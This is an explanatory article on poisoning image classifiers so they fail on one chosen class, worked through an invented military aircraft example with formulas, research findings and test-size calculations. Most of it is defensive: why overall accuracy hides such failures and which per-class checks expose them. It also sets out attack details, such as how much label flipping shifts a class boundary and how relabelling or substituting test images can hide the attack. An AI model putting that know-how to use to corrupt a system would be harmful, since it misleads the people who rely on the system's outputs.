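# Targeted misclassification poisoning: training data corrupted so that a classifier fails on one chosen class

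## What it means to poison one class of a classifier

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs, such as photographs, into a fixed list of categories, called classes. Developers build one by collecting examples, labeling each with its class, and running a training procedure that adjusts the program until its answers mostly agree with the labels. Anyone who can tamper with the examples can therefore change how the program behaves without touching its code, which security researchers call data poisoning. Poisoning can make a classifier inaccurate overall, or it can make the classifier miss one kind of object, such as one type of military aircraft, while still working on nearly everything else.

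Take an invented classifier that names 40 types of aircraft from photographs. Its developers train it on 50,000 labelled images and test it on 10,000 others. One type, the one an attacker wants the model to miss, makes up 1% of each set: 500 training images and 100 test images. Trained on honest data, the model names 92% of all test images correctly and 90% of the images of that type. The type the attacker wants missed is the victim class. The wrong class to which its images go instead is the destination class, perhaps a civil airliner. (Much of the research literature uses "target class" for the destination, which is easy to misread.)

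### Learning from labels

Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020), in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, set out the usual training procedure, and it is worth following because the poison enters through it. The training set holds n examples, each an image $x_i$ with a label $y_i$. The model has adjustable parameters θ, which in a large neural network run to many millions of numbers. It turns an image into one probability per class, 40 of them here, and its answer is the class with the highest. A loss function measures how badly those probabilities fit the labels. The common choice is cross-entropy:

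$$\ell(\theta) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log f_\theta(x_i)_{y_i}$$

The term inside the logarithm is the probability that the model gives to the labelled class. The loss is zero if every label gets probability one, and it grows as those probabilities fall. Training then repeats a small correction many times, each time on a random batch of examples:

$$\theta_{new} = \theta_{old} - \eta\nabla_\theta\ell$$

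Here η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step, and the gradient gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Many developers start from a network that someone else has trained on a large dataset, rather than from random parameters. They then retrain either its last layer alone or the whole network on the new data.

This calculation treats the label as correct, so an image of the victim class with the destination label pushes the model towards the wrong answer, just as a correctly labelled image pushes it towards the right one. The finished model is a compromise between the two. Its behaviour on one class depends mostly on the balance of labels among images that resemble that class, and the aircraft example has only 500 such images with correct labels. The other 49,500 images have less influence on the class, but their influence can't be cleanly separated out because all classes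 share the same parameters.

Developers check the trained model on a test set, which is labelled data that they kept out of training. They can show the results in a confusion matrix, a grid with one row for each true class and one column for each class the model assigned. For the aircraft model, the grid is 40 by 40. Correct answers lie on the diagonal, so overall accuracy is the sum of the diagonal divided by the number of test images, here 9,200 out of 10,000. Recall is the diagonal entry in one class's row divided by that row's total, which for the victim type is 90 out of 100. The ten images the clean model misses are elsewhere in the same row, probably spread over a few similar-looking types.

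A successful attack moves images along that row, out of the diagonal cell and into the column of the destination class. The rest of the grid stays roughly the same, and a row of 100 images has little effect on an average over 10,000. This assumes that the test labels are correct. If the test images came from the same corrupted source as the training images, the grid could mislead, so a useful check needs a trusted test set, collected and labelled independently of the training data's suppliers.

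### Poisoning is not evasion

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), separates attacks by the stage at which they happen. Poisoning happens during training, while evasion, the better-known way to fool a classifier, happens afterwards. In evasion, the model itself is sound, but the attacker alters an input so that the model misclassifies it. In one of the taxonomy's examples, black and white stickers caused a classifier to misclassify road signs.

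In the aircraft case, an evader would have to paint or cover every airframe it wanted to hide, and hope that the pattern still worked from different angles and in different light. A poisoner corrupts the training data once, perhaps months earlier, and the classifier then misidentifies the targeted aircraft type without any change to the aircraft's appearance. A model poisoned against a whole class fails on ordinary photographs of that class, so measuring its accuracy on that class separately can reveal the failure. Tests on ordinary photographs reveal little about evasion, because the model still classifies those photographs well.

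Model poisoning, in which the attacker alters the parameters or the training program directly, lies between these. Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu (2025), in *Securing AI Systems*, a guide from the Japan AI Safety Institute, sort attacks by technical method and list what each requires. Data poisoning requires a way to inject training data, model poisoning requires a way to tamper with the model or its training program, and evasion requires some access to the finished model, from submitting inputs to reading its internals. They criticize the NIST scheme, which sorts by objective, for describing the same technique several times. The NIST scheme has three separate identifiers for model poisoning, and five of its categories fall under their single heading of data poisoning.

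The complaint is fair if the task is to list the points where an attacker could corrupt the training data. It is less helpful to someone deciding what to test, because poisons inserted at the same point can have quite different effects, and a test for one will miss another.

### What the attacker may want

Jagielski and colleagues describe each aim an attacker might have by two groups of inputs, those on which the attacker wants the model to fail and those on which it should perform as before. Most differences between kinds of poisoning follow from which inputs are in each group.

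| Aim | Where the model should fail | Where it should keep working | In the aircraft example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Availability | Everywhere | No requirement | Overall accuracy falls far below 92% |
| Targeted | A few inputs chosen in advance | All other inputs | One known photograph gets the wrong name |
| Class or subpopulation | All inputs of one kind, including ones nobody has yet seen | All other inputs | New photographs of the victim type get the wrong name |
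| Backdoor | Inputs that carry a chosen pattern, the trigger | All inputs without the trigger | An aircraft gets the wrong name only if it bears a certain mark |

Of these aims, only the backdoor requires the attacker to alter the classifier's input as well as its training data.

The third row is the contribution of Jagielski and colleagues, who present it as a point on a scale between the first two. They define a filter function F that returns 1 for inputs in the chosen group and 0 for the rest. If F picks out a single photograph, the attack is a targeted one. If it picks out everything, the attack is on availability. The interesting cases are in the middle, and for those they define two quantities. Write A(D) for the model that training produces from clean data D, and A(D ∪ P) for the one it produces after the attacker adds the poison P. Then

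$$\text{target damage} = E\big[\mathbf{1}(A(D\cup P)(x)\neq y)-\mathbf{1}(A(D)(x)\neq y)\;\big|\;F(x)=1\big]$$

which is the error rate of the poisoned model on the chosen group minus the error rate of the clean one. Collateral damage is the same difference over the inputs where F(x) = 0. If poison took recall on the victim type from 90% to 40%, the target damage would be 50 percentage points. Jagielski and colleagues measure both on test data that played no part in building the attack, which is the right way to do it: an attacker who wants to hide a type of aircraft cannot know in advance which photographs the model will see.

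A subpopulation, in their usage, is any set of inputs that are close together by some measure, and it need not have its own label. A whole class is the easy case because the label identifies its members.

The definition of target damage does not depend on which wrong answer the model gives. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than a hundred papers on poisoning, treats this as a separate choice. An error-generic attack aims for any wrong class, while an error-specific attack aims for a particular one. The difference matters to a defender because misses concentrated in one column of the confusion matrix look suspicious, while misses scattered over thirty columns look like the result of a class that is hard to classify.

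Researchers disagree about how to categorize attacks on a whole class. Vassilev and colleagues place subpopulation attacks under targeted poisoning, which they count as a violation of integrity. Zhao and Lao (2020), in *Towards Class-Oriented Poisoning Attacks Against Neural Networks*, call theirs an availability attack carried out class by class, because earlier integrity attacks targeted selected images rather than kinds of object. Integrity seems the better category. Cinà and colleagues define an integrity violation as malicious activity that escapes detection while normal operation continues, and a missile detector that misses only missiles fits that definition closely. Because the literature uses both terms, a search for only one will miss many of the papers.

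Vassilev and colleagues note that availability poisoning usually shows up in standard performance figures because it degrades them so much. The same cannot be assumed of an attack on one small class, even if it is called availability poisoning.

### The class-oriented attack

Zhao and Lao pose two problems, using a military image classifier as the example. In the first, the poisoned model classifies everything as a missile, including birds and planes, which causes panic or sets off an anti-missile system. In the second, the model no longer recognises missiles but otherwise works as it should. They call the class that the second model misses the "victim class". Their "supplanter class" is the destination class, the one assigned to the misclassified images.

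They write the second aim as an optimisation problem with two levels. With the notation slightly trimmed, it reads:

$$\max_{D_p}\sum_{(x,y)\in D_{val}} L\big[F_{\theta^*}(x),\,y_v\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \theta^*\in\arg\min_\theta\sum_{(x,y)\in D_{tr}\cup D_p} L\big[F_\theta(x),\,y_{\bar v}\big]$$

In the right-hand part, the developer fits parameters θ* to the clean data $D_{tr}$ together with the poison $D_p$. In the left-hand part, the attacker chooses the poison to maximize the loss on the victim label $y_v$ on validation data. The symbol $y_{\bar v}$ stands for the labels of the other classes. The attacker's problem is difficult because a candidate poison can be judged only by its effect on the trained model, and for a neural network there is no easy way to calculate how a change in the data affects the final parameters.

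The formula states the aim only loosely. Read literally, its outer part rewards a model that never predicts the victim label, and it has no penalty for mistakes on other classes. The intent to spare those classes appears only in the surrounding text and, indirectly, in the labels of the inner problem. A more exact statement of the aim is large target damage with collateral damage near zero.

Instead of solving the two-level problem, Zhao and Lao take an equal number of images from every class. They adjust the pixels of each victim image so that an existing model detects more features of the true class and fewer of the destination class, then give it the destination label. An image with no features of the destination class should move the boundary between the two classes furthest. For images of the other classes, they strengthen the features of the true class and leave the label correct. These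 images help keep the other classes stable, because poison drawn from one class alone tends to disturb neighbouring classes too.

They tested this on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, with trucks as the victim class and airplanes as the destination. Their measure, the change-from-target rate, amounts to the recall that a class loses (the printed formula has the opposite sign, but the results count losses as positive). Trucks lost 51 percentage points. The worst-hit other class, deer, lost about 5, and recall on airplanes rose by 7. For comparison, they tried plain relabelling. Flipping the labels of the truck images alone lowered recall on trucks by only 8 points. Flipping the labels of all the poison images lowered it by 18 points but lowered recall on deer by 33, which defeats the purpose of targeting trucks.

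These figures come from conditions that favoured the attacker, who supplied half of a small retraining set used to update an existing model. That is a great deal of control, even though only one class in ten received false labels and most of the attacker's data was labelled correctly. Trucks are about a tenth of the test images, so overall accuracy would have dropped by five to six points, which an attentive buyer would notice. On ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 classes, 100 poisoned images alongside 1,000 clean ones reduced the victim class's recall by 62 points, although Zhao and Lao found the damage to other classes harder to control there. The experiments show that poison can target one class, but not how little would be needed when a developer trains from scratch on a large, mostly clean dataset.

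### What the attacker may know and control

Results like these depend heavily on what the experimenter assumes the attacker knows. Cinà and colleagues divide this knowledge into three parts: the clean training data, the model and its training method, and the inputs the model will later face. In a white-box setting, the attacker knows all three. Few real attackers know this much, but the assumption gives a worst case for testing defences. In a black-box setting, the attacker knows little or nothing about the system, and Vassilev and colleagues use "gray-box" for everything in between. Zhao and Lao mainly assume an attacker who knows the learning algorithm, its settings and the clean data, though they say the model's architecture and pretrained weights would be enough.

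Jagielski and colleagues assume a much less capable attacker. It can add new examples to the training set, but it cannot see, change or delete the existing ones, and it cannot see the model's parameters. It has a separate dataset of the same general kind and enough computing power to train a comparable model. They also assume at first that it knows the model's architecture, but later drop this assumption. This is roughly the position of someone who posts images around the internet and waits for a developer to collect them.

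Control over labels makes a large difference. If an outside contractor labels the aircraft photographs, a dishonest employee there could mark images of the victim type as airliners without changing any pixels. According to Vassilev and colleagues, such label flipping is so clearly effective for targeted attacks that research has concentrated on attackers who cannot change labels. But they are describing attacks on a handful of chosen inputs, and the 8-point loss on trucks shows that making a classifier fail on a whole class can be harder.

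Other attackers control the images but not the labels. The buyer's own analysts may label whatever a supplier sends, in which case the attacker needs clean-label poison, meaning altered images whose labels still look right to a person. In a similar real incident, according to Vassilev and colleagues, someone submitted many similar but not identical samples of one ransomware family through a virus-sharing platform to make the VirusTotal service misclassify that family. Such services take their labels from anti-virus signatures or other outside methods, so the person submitting a file does not choose its label.

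The attacker may also supply the model itself. A developer who downloads a pretrained network inherits whatever its makers put there, and one who outsources the whole training job, including the data, never learns what data the contractor used. Cinà and colleagues point out that it makes no sense for such a contractor to attack overall accuracy, because the customer will test the delivered model and reject it. An attack on one class can pass that test if the customer checks only overall accuracy. Vassilev and colleagues cite an attack that doesn't require corrupt data. It manipulates only the randomness used in training, and can lower recall on chosen classes.

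Finally, papers report the amount of poison as a share of different totals. Cinà and colleagues count anything up to 10% of the training set as small. In the aircraft example, that would be 5,000 images, ten times as many as the victim type has. Jagielski and colleagues measure their poisoning rate against the group under attack, so a rate of 0.5 against the victim type means 250 added images, about 0.5% of the whole set. Zhao and Lao measure theirs against all the data used for retraining, so the same rate would mean 25,000 images out of 50,000.

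## Why overall accuracy hides the failure and which measures show it

A short calculation shows how little a small class can affect overall accuracy. Let b be the victim class's share of the test set, r its recall, and a the accuracy on all the other images. Then

$$\text{accuracy} = b\,r + (1-b)\,a$$

An attack changes recall from $r_0$ to $r_1$ and lowers a by c, the collateral damage. Subtracting the accuracy after the attack from the accuracy before it gives

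$$\text{loss of accuracy} = b(r_0 - r_1) + (1-b)\,c$$

If poisoning does not reduce accuracy on the other classes, overall accuracy cannot fall by more than b, the targeted class's share of the test images, even when the model misses every image of that class. In the aircraft example, b is 0.01. If poisoning cuts recall on the victim type from 90% to 10%, the model misclassifies 80 more images, correct answers fall from 9,200 to 9,120, and overall accuracy falls from 92% to 91.2%.

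The loss can be even smaller, because c can be slightly negative. A model that has almost stopped predicting the victim class also stops mistaking other aircraft for it, and may now classify some of those images correctly.

In *Poisoned Acoustics*, a preprint on classifiers that recognise vehicles by sound, Dahme (2025) derives the same limit and concludes that attacks on rare classes are "provably invisible" to anyone who monitors only overall accuracy. He takes b, the target class's share, from the training data, but the limit depends on the class's share of the test set. The two shares are sure to be close only if developers split one collection at random. He also claims that the limit holds for every method of attack, but it holds only for attacks that do no net damage to other classes.

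A tester can raise b, the target class's share of the test set, by changing the mix of test images. With 250 images of each of the 40 aircraft types, b would be 2.5% and the same attack would lower overall accuracy by 2 points. Averaging the 40 recalls gives the same drop (80/40 = 2 points) without new images, because each class counts for one fortieth whatever its size. That is larger than 0.8 points, but still small for the near-total loss of one aircraft type. With 1,000 classes, the average would fall by 0.08 points.

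### Ordinary variation between training runs

Training involves chance, so running the same program twice on the same data produces two slightly different models. If accuracy normally varied by several points from run to run, nobody would notice a loss of 0.8 points. Dahme makes this argument about his own victim class, trucks. He puts the loss at about 2.9 points and calls it "below training-run variance", but he gives no measurement of that variance, and most published measurements are well below 2.9 points.

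The largest set of repeated runs comes from *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (Jordan, 2023). Jordan trained the same network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, whose test set also has 10,000 images. The standard deviation of accuracy was 0.15 points, but the best run beat the worst by 1.4 points. *Randomness in Neural Network Training* (Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports standard deviations between 0.05 and 0.28 points for networks of the widely used ResNet family, and up to 0.91 for a small network without a common stabilising technique. *Problems and Opportunities in Training Deep Learning Software Systems* (Pham, Qian and colleagues, 2020) reports a standard deviation of 0.8 points and a range of 2.8 for a larger network trained 16 times on CIFAR-100, a relative of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes.

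Recent work on more specialised tasks reports standard deviations of a similar size, though each comes from only three runs. The standard deviation was 0.12 to 0.38 points on a variant of ImageNet in *Adaptive Observation Control for Active Visual Recognition* (2026). It was 0.23 to 0.69 points on 656 retinal photographs in *Data-Quality-Aware Fundus Classification with Anatomy-Guided Glaucoma Assessment and Cross-Dataset Evaluation* (2026), and 0.71 points for an acne-grading system in *CG-HAF* (2026).

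Much of the difference between these figures probably comes from the size of the test sets. Jordan found that in a fully trained network the errors on different test images are almost independent of each other. If $\varepsilon_i$ is the share of runs that get image i wrong, the variance of accuracy over n test images is then close to

$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i)$$

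For his own runs, the formula predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and he measured 0.149. For a given average error rate, the sum is largest when all images are equally hard, so the maximum standard deviation can be calculated in advance. Pham and colleagues had 2,500 test images and an accuracy of about 80%, which gives a maximum of 0.8 points, the same as they measured. For the aircraft model, with 10,000 test images and an accuracy of 92%, the maximum is 0.27 points.

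A loss of 0.8 points is therefore about three standard deviations, and a developer with a dozen clean runs for comparison would probably notice it. But a developer whose data is poisoned has no clean runs, because retraining on the same data produces another poisoned model with an accuracy near 91.2%. The buyer sees a single figure and compares it with the contract's requirement, perhaps 90%, or with last year's model, which was trained on different images. The failure stays hidden mainly because there is no clean baseline, and random variation plays a smaller part than Dahme suggests.

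The problem is worse for real systems. Jordan's result does not hold when the test images differ in kind from the training images, because then some runs really are better than others. Such differences are likely when aircraft are photographed in new places or with new sensors. Many developers have also never measured how much their results vary between runs. In a survey by Pham and colleagues, only about a fifth of the 225 papers that trained and evaluated neural networks used repeated runs to measure this variation.

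### Measures that show the failure

The simplest measure is recall computed separately for each class. In this example, the targeted class's recall falls from 90% to 10%. With 100 test images, a recall of 90% and independent errors, Jordan's formula gives a standard deviation of at most 3 points between ordinary runs. The drop in recall is about 27 times that size, while the drop in overall accuracy is only three times the standard deviation of overall accuracy.

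Scores for single classes are noisier than overall accuracy. Zhuang and colleagues found that accuracy on the most variable class had a standard deviation 4 times that of overall accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 23 times on CIFAR-100. Much of this is because each class has fewer test images, which would give ratios of about 3 and 10 if errors were independent. In experiments by Pham and colleagues, recall on bees, with 22 test images, was 72.7% in one run and 22.7% in another. Recall on camels, with 21 images, ranged from 38.1% to 90.5% even with every random seed fixed. The remaining variation came from the software and hardware, such as rounding errors that depend on the order in which a graphics processor finishes its parallel calculations. The acne system in *CG-HAF* varied less, with recall on the "severe" grade ranging from 72% to 81% over three runs, while overall accuracy varied by only 1.4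 points.

A classifier that fails on a whole class has not necessarily been poisoned, because ordinary training occasionally produces the same failure. When Pham and colleagues trained a small network to read handwritten digits, one run in 16 failed on a single digit that other runs recognised almost perfectly. The best and worst runs differed in overall accuracy by 10.8 points, close to the 10 points that the formula for b gives for one digit in ten. Retraining from a different random start is an easy next step, because a chance failure will probably disappear, while one caused by the data will return. A failure that returns may still come from accidental labelling mistakes or too few examples.

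The confusion matrix shows which classes the misclassified images were assigned to. In the aircraft example, suppose the model labels all 80 newly misclassified fighter images as one civil airliner. Models trained on clean data also concentrate their mistakes, but usually on types that look alike, such as two versions of the same fighter, so 80 fighters labeled as an airliner would need an explanation. If the attack didn't direct the errors to one class, the 80 images would be spread across the other classes at about two per class, and the low recall would be the only strong sign.

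An attack with a single destination class also lowers that class's precision, the share of images labelled as the class that belong to it. Suppose the test set has 250 airliners. The clean model recognises 230 of them and also labels 20 other aircraft as airliners, so precision is 230/250, or 92%. The attack adds 80 false airliners, and precision falls to 230/330, about 70%. With 2,500 airliners in the test set and the same rates, it would fall only to 89%. An attacker who is free to choose would therefore prefer a common destination class. Unlike recall, precision depends on the mix of classes in the test set, so a laboratory figure may not hold in the field.

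The victim class's own column shrinks at the same time. If the clean model also misclassified ten other aircraft as the victim class, it predicted that class 100 times, while the poisoned model predicts it about 20 times. Counting predictions requires no true labels, so an operator who knows roughly how common an aircraft type is could check for this drop on images from the field, although a real change in traffic could cause the same drop.

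Many papers report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, for each class. The victim's F1 falls from 0.90 to 0.17, but the average over the 40 classes, with 250 airliners as the destination, falls by just over 2 points, about the same as mean recall. Averaging over classes therefore hides the failure, as overall accuracy does. In *CG-HAF* the average F1 ranged from 0.822 to 0.845 over three honest runs, so a fall of 2 points would have looked like chance.

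The lowest recall of any class is a better single number, because the other 39 classes cannot dilute it. However, unpoisoned models can have weak classes too. Guthrie, Oughton and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bench CLS*, tested how well large pretrained models recognise infrastructure in satellite images. F1 was 85.3% for airports but only 27.5% to 46.2% for many kinds of power facility. The worst-class score for such a model would already be poor, so a poisoned class could go unnoticed among the weak ones. It makes more sense to compare each class's score with the level required for that class, or with its score in an earlier model.

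### How many test images are needed

Suppose the buyer requires 90% recall on the victim type and wants to know how many images would reveal a fall to 70%. The standard tool is a one-sided binomial test. The buyer counts the misses and rejects the model if so many would occur no more than 5% of the time with a true recall of 90%. The test's power is the chance that it rejects a model whose recall really has fallen, and 80% is a common goal. A textbook approximation gives the number of images:

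$$n \approx \left(\frac{z_\alpha\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + z_\beta\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_0-p_1}\right)^2$$

Here $p_0$ is the required recall and $p_1$ is the recall after the attack. The constants $z_\alpha$ and $z_\beta$ are 1.645 and 0.842 for a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power. The result is about 20 images, which is slightly too few. Misses come in whole numbers, and with 20 images the buyer must see five misses before raising an alarm, which lowers the power to 76%. An exact calculation gives 25 images.

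| Fall in recall | Classes tested | Images per class, approximate | Images per class, exact | Reject at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% to 70% | 1 | 20 | 25 | 6 misses |
| 90% to 85% | 1 | 250 | 270 | 36 misses |
| 90% to 70% | 40 | 42 | 51 | 13 misses |

The last row is for a buyer who doesn't know which class an attacker might have chosen and so tests all 40. With 25 images per class and a true recall of 90% everywhere, there is about a 74% chance that at least one sound class fails. The usual remedy is to divide the 5% limit on false alarms by 40, so that each sound class fails at most 0.125% of the time. The exact number of images needed then rises to 51 per class, or 2,040 in all. With the approximate figure of 42 per class, the power would be only 64%.

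To detect a drop in recall from 90% to 85% in any of the 40 classes, the buyer would need roughly 600 test images of each class. If recall has fallen to 10%, five images per class are enough, even when all 40 classes are tested. A rule that rejects at four or more misses out of five has a power of about 92%. An attacker who settles for a partial failure is therefore much harder to catch, but the model will still recognise the aircraft most of the time.

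The aircraft example, with 100 victim images, falls in between. Testing that class alone would detect a fall in recall to about 81% four times in five. Under the stricter rule for 40 classes, recall would have to fall to about 76% to be detected as often.

All these figures are for testing the model against a fixed requirement. If the buyer instead compares it with an older model, the test usually needs more images because the older model's recall is also an estimate. The calculation also assumes that the images are independent. A hundred frames from one video of one aircraft on one runway provide little more information than a single photograph.

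A confidence interval shows how uncertain a measured recall is. If the model recognises 90 of 100 images of a class, the 95% interval for its true recall runs from 82% to 95%. If it recognises 18 of 20, the measured recall is still 90%, but the interval runs from 68% to 99%. For 3 of 3, it runs from 29% to 100%. A table of recalls without either intervals or image counts can make a class look safe when the test set contains very few images of it.

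### The argument that testing would catch it

If five images can expose a complete failure, it seems reasonable to expect that someone would notice. Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues at TNO, a Dutch research institute, make this argument in *AutoDetect* (2025), a study of poisoning in military object detectors, models that locate objects in an image as well as naming them. They considered an attack that makes a detector fail completely on one class without any trigger, but set it aside because "this will be noticed during extensive model evaluation and testing". They studied a backdoor instead, with a visible patch as the trigger.

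They offer no experiment or citation for the claim, but the arithmetic supports it when a labelled class fails completely. The claim is weaker for partial failures, which they do not discuss. It also depends on how "extensive" the testing is. Testing can miss even a complete failure if the tester reports only averages, has too few images of the class, takes the test labels from the poisoned source, or has no label for the victim.

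Reliance on averages is the easiest of these problems to fix, because the test results already contain the per-class figures. It is hard to establish how often military buyers rely on averages alone. In *Data Poisoning Primer*, a memorandum for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, Hershkovitz (2026) writes that routine monitoring concentrates on aggregate figures and that well-made attacks keep accuracy within about 1% of a clean model's. The aircraft attack would fall within that margin. But the memorandum summarises other research, the passage mainly concerns backdoors, and Hershkovitz does not survey what defence buyers check. Practice elsewhere is mixed, though *Infra-Bench CLS* does include scores and confusion matrices for individual classes.

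Guthrie and colleagues left wind farms and port terminals out of their results because their collection of 18,756 images in 13 classes had only three samples of each, too few for a reliable score. They also excluded water works, whose appearance varies too much between regions. These exclusions are reasonable in a benchmark, but in an acceptance test they would let a model miss every wind farm without lowering its score. Three images would still provide some evidence if the clean model recognised the class 90% of the time, since two misses would be suspicious. But if the clean model's recall were only 30%, it would miss all three about a third of the time.

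Military data is probably even scarcer. Liezenga and colleagues had to assemble their own set of military vehicle images because so few were available, and they describe the set as limited in size and variety. They call for large, representative military datasets, without which they say the risk of poisoning can't be judged. This weakens their argument, because the extensive testing they rely on needs the same kind of data.

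Using a detector also affects which measures show the failure, because a poisoned detector can miss a fighter entirely instead of labelling it an airliner. The precision of the other classes then stays the same, and the failure appears in the confusion matrix only if the matrix has an extra column for undetected objects.

When the victim has no label of its own, per-class measures cannot isolate its errors. Suppose a model labels all military aircraft simply as "military aircraft", and one type makes up 5% of that class in the test set. Misclassifying every example of that type lowers the class's recall by at most 5 percentage points, for the same reason that misclassifying an entire class lowers overall accuracy by at most b, the class's share of the test set.

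### When the test labels are poisoned too

If developers split one corrupted collection at random into training and test sets, the wrong answers the model has learned may be scored as correct. Whether this hides the failure depends on how many test labels are wrong. The poisoned aircraft model now classifies 10 of the 100 victim images correctly, labels 80 as airliners and gets the other 10 wrong as before. If the attacker has also relabelled 30 of those 100 test images, picked at random, as airliners, about 24 of the 30 now count as correct. But the model classifies only about 7 of the 70 correctly labelled images correctly, so the reported recall is still about 10%. Relabelling or deleting all 100 would hide the collapse.

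| What happened to the 100 victim test images | Left under the victim's label | Reported recall | Reported overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 10% | 91.2% |
| 30 relabelled as airliners | 70 | 10% | 91.4% |
| All relabelled as airliners | 0 | None | 91.9% |
| All removed | 0 | None | 92.0% |

In the last two rows the reported accuracy is almost back to its clean value of 92%. The class count reveals the attack to anyone who checks it, because a test set that should contain 100 images of the type now contains none. Software that skips empty classes will report on 39 types instead of 40 without warning. A more careful attacker might leave the ten images that the model still recognises and relabel the rest, which would make the reported recall 100%. The attacker would have to guess accurately which images the finished model will get right, and the count would still have fallen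 by 90%.

Checking counts does not reveal the attack if the attacker substitutes other images. Suppose the photographs filed under the victim's name, in both the training and test sets, show an aircraft that is not on the list of 40. The model learns to give that aircraft the victim's name. The reported recall and the counts are normal, even though the test contains no images of the real victim type. Only someone who opens the images and can recognise the aircraft would find the substitution.

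Even when nobody has poisoned the data, test labels often come from the same source as the training labels. Guthrie and colleagues took both sets of labels from OpenStreetMap, a map that volunteers edit. They separated the two sets geographically, in blocks 200 km wide, so that the model could not score well by memorising neighbouring scenes, but this does not correct labels that are wrong in both sets. When they checked 376 power facilities in Maine and New Hampshire against grid operators' maps and other sources, they found that volunteers had often confused two kinds of substation. If a model trained on these labels repeats the mistake, a test that uses the same labels can count its answer as correct.

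Their comparison covered one region and a few kinds of facility, but it is the right sort of check, and it is practical for a test set. Fifty-one images of each of 40 aircraft types come to 2,040 images, far fewer than the 50,000 training images. The buyer's own analysts could collect and label them without using anything from the supplier.

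## Changing the labels of one class

A dishonest employee could relabel training images. *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* (2025) also lists attackers who break into a labelling tool or control some of the crowd workers who do the labelling. In the aircraft example, suppose an attacker picks 150 of the victim type's 500 training images at random and relabels them as airliners.

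### How the two labels compete

The attacker chose the 150 relabelled images at random, so they look like the other 350, and nothing in an image indicates which label it will have. The model gets the lowest loss on these 500 images by giving the victim type a probability of about 70% and the airliner about 30%. The victim type is still more probable, so the model classifies a clear photograph of it correctly.

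Drory, Avidan and colleagues (2018), in *The Resistance to Label Noise in K-NN and CNN*, found this behaviour in real networks. When they trained a network on partly mislabelled images, the probabilities it gave each label for a new image roughly matched the mix of labels among similar training images. The network tended to choose the most common label among those images.

Ambiguous photographs are the first to change sides. Let $p_v$ be the probability, judged from correct labels, that an image shows the victim type, and $p_d$ the probability that it shows the destination class. If the attacker relabels a share η of the victim class at random, a formula from Oyen, Hengartner and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution*, gives the probabilities that an ideal classifier would learn:

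$$q_v = (1-\eta)\,p_v \qquad\qquad q_d = p_d + \eta\,p_v$$

The destination class wins when $q_d$ is larger than $q_v$, which happens when

$$p_d > (1-2\eta)\,p_v$$

With clean labels, η is zero and the classifier picks the more probable class. With η at 0.3, it picks the airliner once the airliner's probability exceeds 40% of the victim's. For an image that could only be one of the two, the decision boundary moves from a victim probability of 50% to 71%. A hazy photograph that the clean model rated 65% victim and 35% airliner is now rated 45.5% victim and 54.5% airliner, so it is classified as an airliner. A sharp photograph rated 95% victim drops to 66.5% and is still classified as the victim. When η reaches one half, the required percentage falls to zero and even the clearest images of the victim are classified as airliners.

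As more labels are changed, an ideal classifier therefore begins to misclassify ambiguous images gradually and the rest quite suddenly. Real networks follow this pattern less closely, partly because they have enough parameters to fit individual wrong labels, a problem noted in *A Comparative Analysis of Influence Signals for Data Debugging* (2025).

The formula does not include the size of the whole training set. The boundary moves because the 150 changed labels are 30% of the victim type, even though they are only 0.3% of the 50,000 images. If the developers added another 50,000 images of other aircraft, the poisoning rate over the whole set would halve to 0.15%, but the mix of labels among images of the victim type would stay the same. If they had 5,000 images of the victim type, the same 150 changed labels would be 3% of the class, and the boundary would move only from 50% to about 52%.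 A poisoning rate over the whole set is therefore a poor measure of the danger to a rare class unless the size of that class is also given.

### Random errors do much less harm

If 150 labelling errors were spread randomly across the whole aircraft set, only one or two would affect the victim type. Random errors do less damage than targeted ones even when they affect as many of the victim type's images, because they are divided among 39 wrong labels.

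| Victim images mislabelled | Still labelled correctly | Labelled airliner, if all errors go there | Labelled airliner, if errors are spread evenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 (30%) | 350 | 150 | about 4 |
| 250 (50%) | 250 | 250 | about 6 |
| 300 (60%) | 200 | 300 | about 8 |

In the last row, the airliner label outnumbers the correct one if all the errors go to airliner, but the correct label still leads by 25 to 1 if the errors are spread out. Oyen and colleagues calculate that with uniformly random errors, the correct label stops being the most common only when the share of errors exceeds (c − 1)/c, where c is the number of classes. This threshold is 90% for ten classes and 97.5% for forty. If all the errors in a class go to one wrong label, the threshold is 50%, however many classes there are. Small networks that they trained on artificial data followed this pattern closely.

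The choice of images matters as well. Oyen and colleagues also relabelled the examples furthest from any class boundary, which a classifier should find easiest, and gave each the label of the nearest other class. Accuracy then fell significantly with only 10% to 20% of labels wrong. Drory and colleagues found a similar effect with handwritten digits. A network still reached nearly 100% accuracy when 20% of labels were wrong at random, but accuracy dropped to about 80% when the same number of errors fell on tight groups of similar images, all relabelled alike. Such a group contains no correctly labelled images to counter the wrong label, which is useful to an attacker targeting a subgroup of a class that has no label of its own.

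Random errors can also harm single classes. *Effects of Training Data Quality on Classifier Performance* (2026) examines classifiers for viral genetic sequences. Randomly changing labels made a neural network stop predicting one virus, SARS. This began at much lower error rates than it did in a random forest, which combines many decision trees. The study does not explain the network's erratic behaviour.

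Systematic labelling errors also occur without an attacker. *A Robust Learning Framework for Deep-Learning-Based Radar Target Detection* (2026) gives the example of small vessels mislabelled as buoys because their radar echoes are similar. Large vessels are rarely mislabelled this way. Finding many examples of one class labelled as another is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that someone mislabelled them deliberately.

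### Leaving examples out

An attacker who controls the collection of images can simply withhold some of the victim type. Omission weakens the correct label without strengthening a rival. If a share η of the victim's images is missing at random, the same reasoning has the destination class win when

$$p_d > (1-\eta)\,p_v$$

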